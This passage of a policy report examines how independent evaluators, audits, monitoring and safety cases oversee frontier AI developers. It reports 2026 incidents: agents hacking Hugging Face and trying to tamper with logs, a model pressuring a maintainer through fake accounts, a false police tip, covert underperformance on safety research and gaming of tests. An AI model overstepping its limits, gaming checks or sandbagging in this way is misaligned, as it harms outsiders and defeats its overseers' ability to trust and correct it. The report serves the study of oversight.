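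OpenAI also has to approve each Transluce employee who takes part. This lets it screen for security problems and conflicts of interest, as any company would want to, but it could also use its approval to keep out a capable critic.

Two of the arrangements involve closer business ties. Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership in December 2025 to help large companies adopt Claude, so Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, also profits when Claude sells. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and Mowshowitz thinks its role at OpenAI looks much like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but outsiders might still wonder how Goodfire would treat a customer that had valued it so highly.

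Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone they were auditing would normally have to step aside. By that standard, some METR employees might not be able to work on Anthropic.

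Some of these ties come from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and many of whom consider AI a threat to humanity's survival. Anthropic drew some of its early investors and staff from the movement, and so did several of the organisations that evaluate it. Critics worry that people who share friends and assumptions will give each other the benefit of the doubt, and will concentrate on catastrophe while neglecting harms such as discrimination. Supporters answer that few other people studied catastrophic AI risk when it was unfashionable, so excluding everyone with such ties would rule out many of the most qualified evaluators. The critics have the stronger argument about appearances, because more people would believe the same report from an evaluator with no social connection to Anthropic than from METR.

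METR's published work is the best evidence of how independent it is in practice. It has severely criticised Anthropic's risk report, disagreed about a threshold and told readers about the redactions. But METR agreed in both of its autumn reviews that the risk was low, so nobody yet knows what would happen if it concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to keep running.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations have tried to set a minimum standard. Their open letter of 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks developers to accept five conditions:

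- Evaluators control their own reports, have no ownership ties or other significant business with the developer, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
- Each developer brings in several organisations with different expertise and encourages them to publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators can disclose their methods, findings and terms and speak directly to the board, and the developer can redact only to protect certain interests, for a limited time.
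- Developers can't punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive such a dispute.
- Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, including frank one-to-one conversations with staff.

The letter's signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Arvind Narayanan and Miranda Bogen, who are both sceptical of much current testing. The heads of several evaluation organisations also signed it and would benefit if developers agreed, but most of the conditions would be familiar to any financial auditor. OpenAI's programme meets the condition on using several organisations, and its terms let Transluce take concerns directly to the board committee, but the programme clearly fails the condition on access. Accenture's role at Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the ban on other significant business.

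*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas and seven principles that OpenAI wants outside assessors to follow, including giving the company time to fix a problem before they publish it. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding about poor management. A company might also use the delay to hold back bad news until after a launch.

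*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a change in how pollution auditors are chosen, paid and checked. In Gujarat, India, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the environmental regulator, working with the researchers, instead assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

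The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the source of payment alone mattered. Inspectors can also re-measure smoke more easily than they can repeat an investigation of an AI company. But developers and regulators could copy the design. For each developer, an independent body would choose one evaluator and pay it from a common fund, and the developer would choose another. Both would examine the same claims. If the two kinds of evaluator were equally critical over several years, worries about who pays and who knows whom would look exaggerated. If the evaluators chosen by developers were consistently more lenient, developers should lose the right to choose.

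### Whether companies act on the findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, examines what companies did after outsiders told them about a risk. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports from March 2023 to August 2026 by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, then narrowed down the findings in stages.

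| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Those that also met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Those with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

The last figure is 86.0 per cent of the 179. A response counted only if the company documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and stated explicitly that the finding had prompted it. A promise to keep improving safety would not have counted. The first filter removed more than 900 findings, so reports that a model did well and complaints about AI in general do not dilute the result.

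The study shows that companies documented a response to at least 25 of the 179 findings, or 14 per cent, but the share that led to a repair could be far higher. The other 86 per cent, counted as no response, may include findings that companies acted on. A developer may repair a weakness quietly because attackers could use an announcement to target older versions. It may already have known about the problem from its own red team, and so have no reason to credit an outsider. It may also retrain the model against a whole class of attacks without listing every report that described one.

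If a company doesn't have to answer a finding, outsiders can't tell whether it quietly fixed the problem or neglected it, and that uncertainty is a fault in the system. The Belfer Center team compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, medicines, energy, transport and finance, and recommended borrowing those industries' formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up.

Governments have done little to fill the gap. Casper and his co-authors found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings (19 per cent), and only one of those cases involved binding action.

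Some outside work has had a visible effect. The fourth break-in came to light while Anthropic was preparing records for METR, and METR (2026) published an updated review of Anthropic's February risk report because it expected the company to revise the public text. But describing a risk better does not reduce it. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring will be a harder test of whether the company heeds outside reviewers, because readers of the next risk report will be able to see whether it has changed the monitoring or only the description.

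Evaluators could rerun the tests behind the 154 findings on the developers' current models to find out how many problems the developers had fixed without saying so. Where a failure persisted, the company would have to explain why. Where a failure had disappeared, the report might not be the cause, because models change for many reasons. Evaluators would also need to test similar weaknesses that nobody had reported, to separate the report's effect from general progress. For future findings, a public register could give each one a number and a deadline for the company to say whether it had fixed the problem, disputed it or accepted the risk. The original evaluator would then repeat the test.

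### New York's compulsory audits of hiring tools

New York City has required companies to commission AI audits for longer than any other jurisdiction. Its 2021 law on automated hiring tools, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

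The auditor mainly calculates the impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, though it risks being sued.

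Few employers have published the bias audits that New York City's Local Law 144 requires. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports, from fewer than 5 per cent of the employers, and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer that publishes no audit may use no such tool, may have decided that the law does not apply, or may be ignoring it.

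New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it ineffective. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline to report a problem with a hiring tool, three quarters of their calls went to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

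Supporters of compulsory audits can fairly say that the city never gave its law a proper trial. A rule for frontier developers would also be easier to enforce, because there are few of them and a revenue threshold leaves less room for a company to exempt itself. But the city's experience suggests that a legal duty isn't enough by itself. Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so they can't complain. Victims of a frontier model's failures may not know which model was responsible either.

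Audits under the New York law could still show whether companies improve a product after an auditor criticises it, which no frontier audit can yet show. Each tool should have a new audit every year, so researchers could track whether its low impact ratios rise. They would need far more than the 18 reports the students found.

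## Do the five measures together catch what each one misses?

Combining the measures can help in two ways. One measure's results can make another more effective, as when interpretability researchers use a red team's findings to decide where to look. Measures used separately can also miss different flaws, so that one catches what another misses. These benefits partly conflict, because researchers who look only where the red team found trouble will miss the same flaws it did.

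### How one measure can help another

Suppose an insurer wants an AI agent to handle claims. Its ethics reviewers ask who might lose out, and one worries about customers who write poor English. They approve the project on condition that the company tests whether the agent treats these customers worse. The red team submits the same claims in good and bad English and finds that the agent asks for more documents when the English is bad. Researchers then change one feature of the writing at a time and discover that spelling mistakes trigger the extra requests. Engineers retrain the model. A year later an auditor reads the reviewers' condition, checks the fix and repeats the red team's test.

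The auditor needs access to the model and to customers' letters. The insurer can give that access more safely if its security controls limit what anyone can copy. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, applies this reasoning to frontier developers. Embedded evaluators can examine more than outsiders usually do, while the company keeps stronger control over its secrets. OpenAI's terms for such evaluators include a secure on-site environment. Weak security gives a company an honest reason to keep auditors out, but also a reason to improve its security.

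GovAI wants embedded assessments to be continuous, with a detailed report at least every quarter. The assessments would start with how a company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and how well the models are aligned. An auditor who reports every quarter can check whether anyone acted on the last report, which the Belfer Center's researchers usually could not tell from public documents.

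OpenAI combined several measures after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. They then built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI is also expanding its use of training rewards for models that recognise a broken task and stop.

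Another OpenAI model, built for long tasks, misbehaved during internal use. OpenAI paused that use and wrote new tests based on the incidents. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the incidents with new monitoring, the monitoring caught much more of the misconduct, and staff judged everything it missed to be minor.

In both cases the chain started with an incident, so the new tests check for behaviour that OpenAI had already seen. Ethics reviewers could have started the chain earlier by asking who outside the company might suffer if a hacking test went wrong.

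### The arithmetic of layers

Five checks that each miss 40 per cent of flaws would together miss only about 1 per cent if their misses were unrelated. The combined share is much higher if some flaws are invisible to all five.

Let *s* be the share of flaws that no check can see, and *m* the share that each check misses overall. Each check then misses a smaller share, *q*, of the flaws that are visible:

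*q* = (*m* − *s*) / (1 − *s*)

If the checks are independent on the visible flaws, all five together miss:

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*⁵

Suppose each check still misses 40 per cent overall, but 20 per cent of flaws are invisible to all of them. Then *q* is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25, and the five checks together miss 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25⁵, or about 20.1 per cent. Smaller blind spots also matter:

| Flaws invisible to all five checks | Flaws each check misses | Flaws all five miss together |
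|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 40% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 5.6% |
| 20% | 40% | 20.1% |

The middle column is the same in every row, so a company that measured each check separately could not tell which row applied to it. Yet about 20 times as many flaws remain in the bottom row as in the top one.

More checks of the same kind would hardly help a company in the bottom row, because even ten of them would still miss 20 per cent of flaws. A new kind of check that caught half of those missed flaws would cut the share to about 10 per cent, even if it caught nothing else. A check with a poor average score can therefore be more useful than a good one that duplicates the others, if it catches flaws they miss.

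The 40 per cent figure is only an illustration, and the five measures are less alike than the calculation implies. An ethics committee and a security engineer look for different faults, so what they miss should overlap less. But an auditor who relies on the red team's results will also miss what the red team missed.

Some evidence suggests that failures overlap. In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, attacks that defeated the most resistant models tended to work on the others as well. OpenAI concluded in July that no single control should be considered fully reliable. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls for overlapping, independent controls to prevent an attack, detect it and limit the damage, so that an attacker would have to defeat all of them at once. Two controls that depend on the same software do not meet that standard, even if an assessor lists them separately.

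### Four failures in 2026

Four incidents from 2026 show which measures detected a serious problem and which missed it. They can't show how often the combination works, because flaws fixed before they cause harm rarely become public.

| Case | Main protections in place | What revealed the problem | What missed it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July | Isolated test environment; security alerts | Hugging Face's disclosure, then an OpenAI security alert | Staff who handled earlier warnings; reasoning monitors did not cover these tests | Wider monitoring, stronger isolation, rules for stopping a test |
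| AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5, July | Outside evaluation, with safeguards reduced | AISI's security team | No live monitoring of the agents' behaviour | Live monitoring; finer network controls |
| Claude on real websites, reported in October | Restrictions on what the model could do | Anthropic's investigation | Checks at the time; one case took two months to detect and report | No live internet access in internal evaluations |
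| GPT-6 Astra's safety research, reported in November | Monitoring | Staff, then a controlled comparison | Most of the monitoring | OpenAI published the finding but had not found the exact cause |

**OpenAI and Hugging Face.** The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on those 198 tasks began looking for answers on other companies' systems.

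OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to the hacking test but advised that the test could continue. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, repaired the affected service and restarted the tests two days later. The leaders handling the incident did not yet understand that the agents were working together.

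The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The security controls had produced useful warnings, but the first public account came from Hugging Face, which announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. The investigation that identified OpenAI's agents as the intruders began only on 19 July, after an alert about OpenAI's own systems.

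OpenAI was monitoring the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this behaviour, so the estimate may make them look more effective than they are.

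Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The contractor, Greenblatt (2026), wrote in a summary that about 1,200 agents had used the shared message board and that their efforts to cheat included trying to tamper with logs. An auditor who relies on logs would therefore need some assurance that the models under investigation could not alter them.

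The same month, AISI gave several models internet access and tested them on a cybersecurity challenge with the cyber safeguards off. AISI reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents against real people or organisations, across 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

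AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. But the team had not noticed the agents' dealings with the maintainer. AISI has since searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Outside evaluation can create risks of its own, so an evaluator that runs powerful agents also needs a security assessment. In this case, the evaluator was a competent public body, but its test exposed strangers to a risk that the developer's customers could not have created with an ordinary safeguarded model.

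On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the effects minimal. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

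These actions are separate from the four break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. After the break-ins, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into categories, to detect a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a sensible response to the break-ins, but it might not stop a model that was deliberately given internet access from entering false information in an ordinary web form. Anthropic's later decision to suspend live internet access for internal evaluations therefore covers more of the danger.

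**GPT-6 Astra and safety research.** In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks with different descriptions. It completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when the work was described as capabilities research and about 10 per cent when it was described as safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

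The gap was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and it grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. OpenAI thinks the model would arguably have been right to openly refuse many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. An ethics committee could have considered those tasks in advance, and staff could then have told the model which work it was free to refuse. But the committee would not have discovered that the model was secretly underperforming. Staff found that by using the model, and a simple comparison confirmed it.

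Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents in which tests reached the real world had different causes but one thing in common: "they weren't being monitored." The lack of monitoring explains much of what happened in July, but Astra is a counterexample, because OpenAI's monitors were running and mostly missed the problem.

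### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can weaken several measures at once. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of all tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 5 per cent. If the next version recognises 80 per cent of tests, the measured rate will fall to 2 per cent, even though the model still misbehaves in 10 per cent of real situations. The developer will report an improvement, an outside evaluator using similar tests will confirm it, and an auditor will find that both reported their results honestly.

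AISI replayed its July scenario and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The drop in attacks may partly reflect real improvement and may partly come from recognising the test, and the attack rate alone can't distinguish the two.

In some replays, AISI also told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not reduce the attack rate, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. The model may not have believed the information, or it may have believed it and attacked anyway. More realistic tests would help with the first problem but not the second.

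A model can also cause harm by wrongly believing that everything is a test. In Anthropic's four earlier break-ins, according to Anthropic, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model might take more risks when it believes it is in a simulation, so training it to be suspicious of tests would be dangerous even if it were always honest.

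Not all of OpenAI's agents made that mistake in July. Some wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was a real outside company and that attacking it was probably unauthorised. A few refused to take part, while others carried on. Many focused their reasoning on how the test would be scored, which OpenAI calls "metagaming". They already had the answer that OpenAI's scoring program required, but they kept attacking for days to satisfy a stricter version they had read about in a public description.

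Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by basing them on real work. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI replays records of its staff's coding sessions with a new model and observes what it does before employees use it outside its isolated environment. Comparing the model's behaviour in these replays with its behaviour under live monitoring would give some indication of how much it changes during tests.

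### Other shared causes of failure

If one company decides what every examiner may look at, they can all miss the same thing. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. The unauthorised internet use in May and the 27 June decision to let the test continue fell outside that week. OpenAI has described those events itself and is still reviewing how it handled them.

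The investigators stated that, apart from exceptions marked in their report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. There is no reason to doubt this, but their report could be complete within its scope and still omit the decisions that gave the agents time to reach Hugging Face. An auditor who could choose which dates to examine would probably have started with the first warning.

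Tests can also fail together because they come from the same source. One outside partner built all the evaluations in which Anthropic's four break-ins occurred. Using a partner saves a developer time and may bring in expertise it lacks, but a fault in the partner's set-up can affect every test it supplies. Ten evaluations from one supplier therefore offer less protection than ten from different suppliers.

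Similarly, developers increasingly use AI to carry out several of these measures. OpenAI has its strongest models attack its test environments and uses other models to read agents' reasoning. Anthropic used Claude to search millions of transcripts of Claude's own behaviour. AI is often the only practical way to examine so much material. But if a model secretly did worse work on safety research, as Astra did, it might write weaker attacks for the red team, build a less sensitive monitor and overlook evidence in the transcripts. A developer could reduce this risk by having people, or a model from another company, repeat a random sample of the work.

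Pressure to release a product is the most ordinary shared cause of failure. A fixed launch date can shorten the red team's testing, the outside evaluator's access and the engineers' time for repairs all at once. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had pressed for faster testing before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has since shown that it can accept delay. In August it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release and held back its largest planned training run, at what it called significant cost.

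### Putting the evidence into a safety case

Someone has to decide whether all this evidence is good enough. In other industries, companies often support that decision with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to stand up to challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides one main claim into sub-claims and gives evidence for each.

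OpenAI moved towards this method in the autumn of 2026. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make it harder to analyse AI models as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants. On 18 November, OpenAI adopted safety cases as part of the process described in its *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release.

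The table illustrates how a safety case for a hacking test could use all five measures. It is not one of OpenAI's own documents. The safety case's main claim is that the test will not cause serious harm to anyone outside the company.

| Sub-claim | Evidence that would support it | Measures involved |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't leave the test environment | An inventory of possible routes out, and failed attempts to use them | Security assessment; red teaming |
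| If it leaves, someone will notice and stop it in time | Timed drills, and monitors that catch planted misconduct | Security assessment; red teaming; explainable AI |
| The model is unlikely to try | Long and impossible tasks, and a search of its reasoning for plans to escape | Red teaming; explainable AI |
| The test is worth the remaining risk to outsiders | A recorded decision by reviewers who could have refused | Ethics review |
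| The evidence above is accurate and complete | Independent checks of records, staff accounts and repeated tests | Third-party audit |

The sub-claims about escape, detection and the model's intentions back one another up. If a model can't escape, it matters less whether it would try. A reviewer should therefore ask whether a single event could make all three false. This happened in July 2026, when the agents tried to escape, the environment did not contain them, and nobody was monitoring their reasoning.

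A safety case written that June might have prevented the break-in, because its author would have needed evidence that someone would notice an escape in time. In looking for that evidence, the author would have discovered that the reasoning monitors did not cover the test. The document could also have listed events that would cancel permission to continue, such as any unauthorised internet access. The warning of 27 June would then have stopped the test until someone senior had reason to restart it. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule for the most serious alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

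An incident on 20 September was an early test of OpenAI's new arrangements. An agent in training gained limited internet access, and the monitoring system detected it within 15 minutes, according to 日本時事新聞. In July, the alert that exposed the agents came 11 days after they returned to the internet. A person began checking the September alert three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

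OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. People still take time to give the order, so monitors also stop the work automatically if they detect that a model has reached the internet. A safety case for the next training run could cite the September incident as evidence of improved detection, as long as it also reported the two and a half hours.

Safety cases can't supply evidence against dangers their writers haven't imagined. A case written before Astra's underperformance came to light might have cited monitors that reliably caught theft, sabotage and attempts to escape. All of that evidence could have been accurate, and the model could still have done poor safety research without setting off an alarm. Writers may also look harder for evidence that supports their claim than for evidence against it, especially if rejection of the case would delay a launch.

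Such arguments are needed earlier than developers used to think. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that AI progress has outpaced several risk management methods because dangers now arise during a model's development. AISI wants to help developers agree on better practices, which could later become formal standards, but does not seek to impose requirements.

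OpenAI's new process relies mainly on its own people during those early stages. An internal safety group can examine each decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. Outsiders test the most capable models before public release. Transluce has access to some safety cases, so it could look for a missing sub-claim, but it can't publish results about unreleased models.
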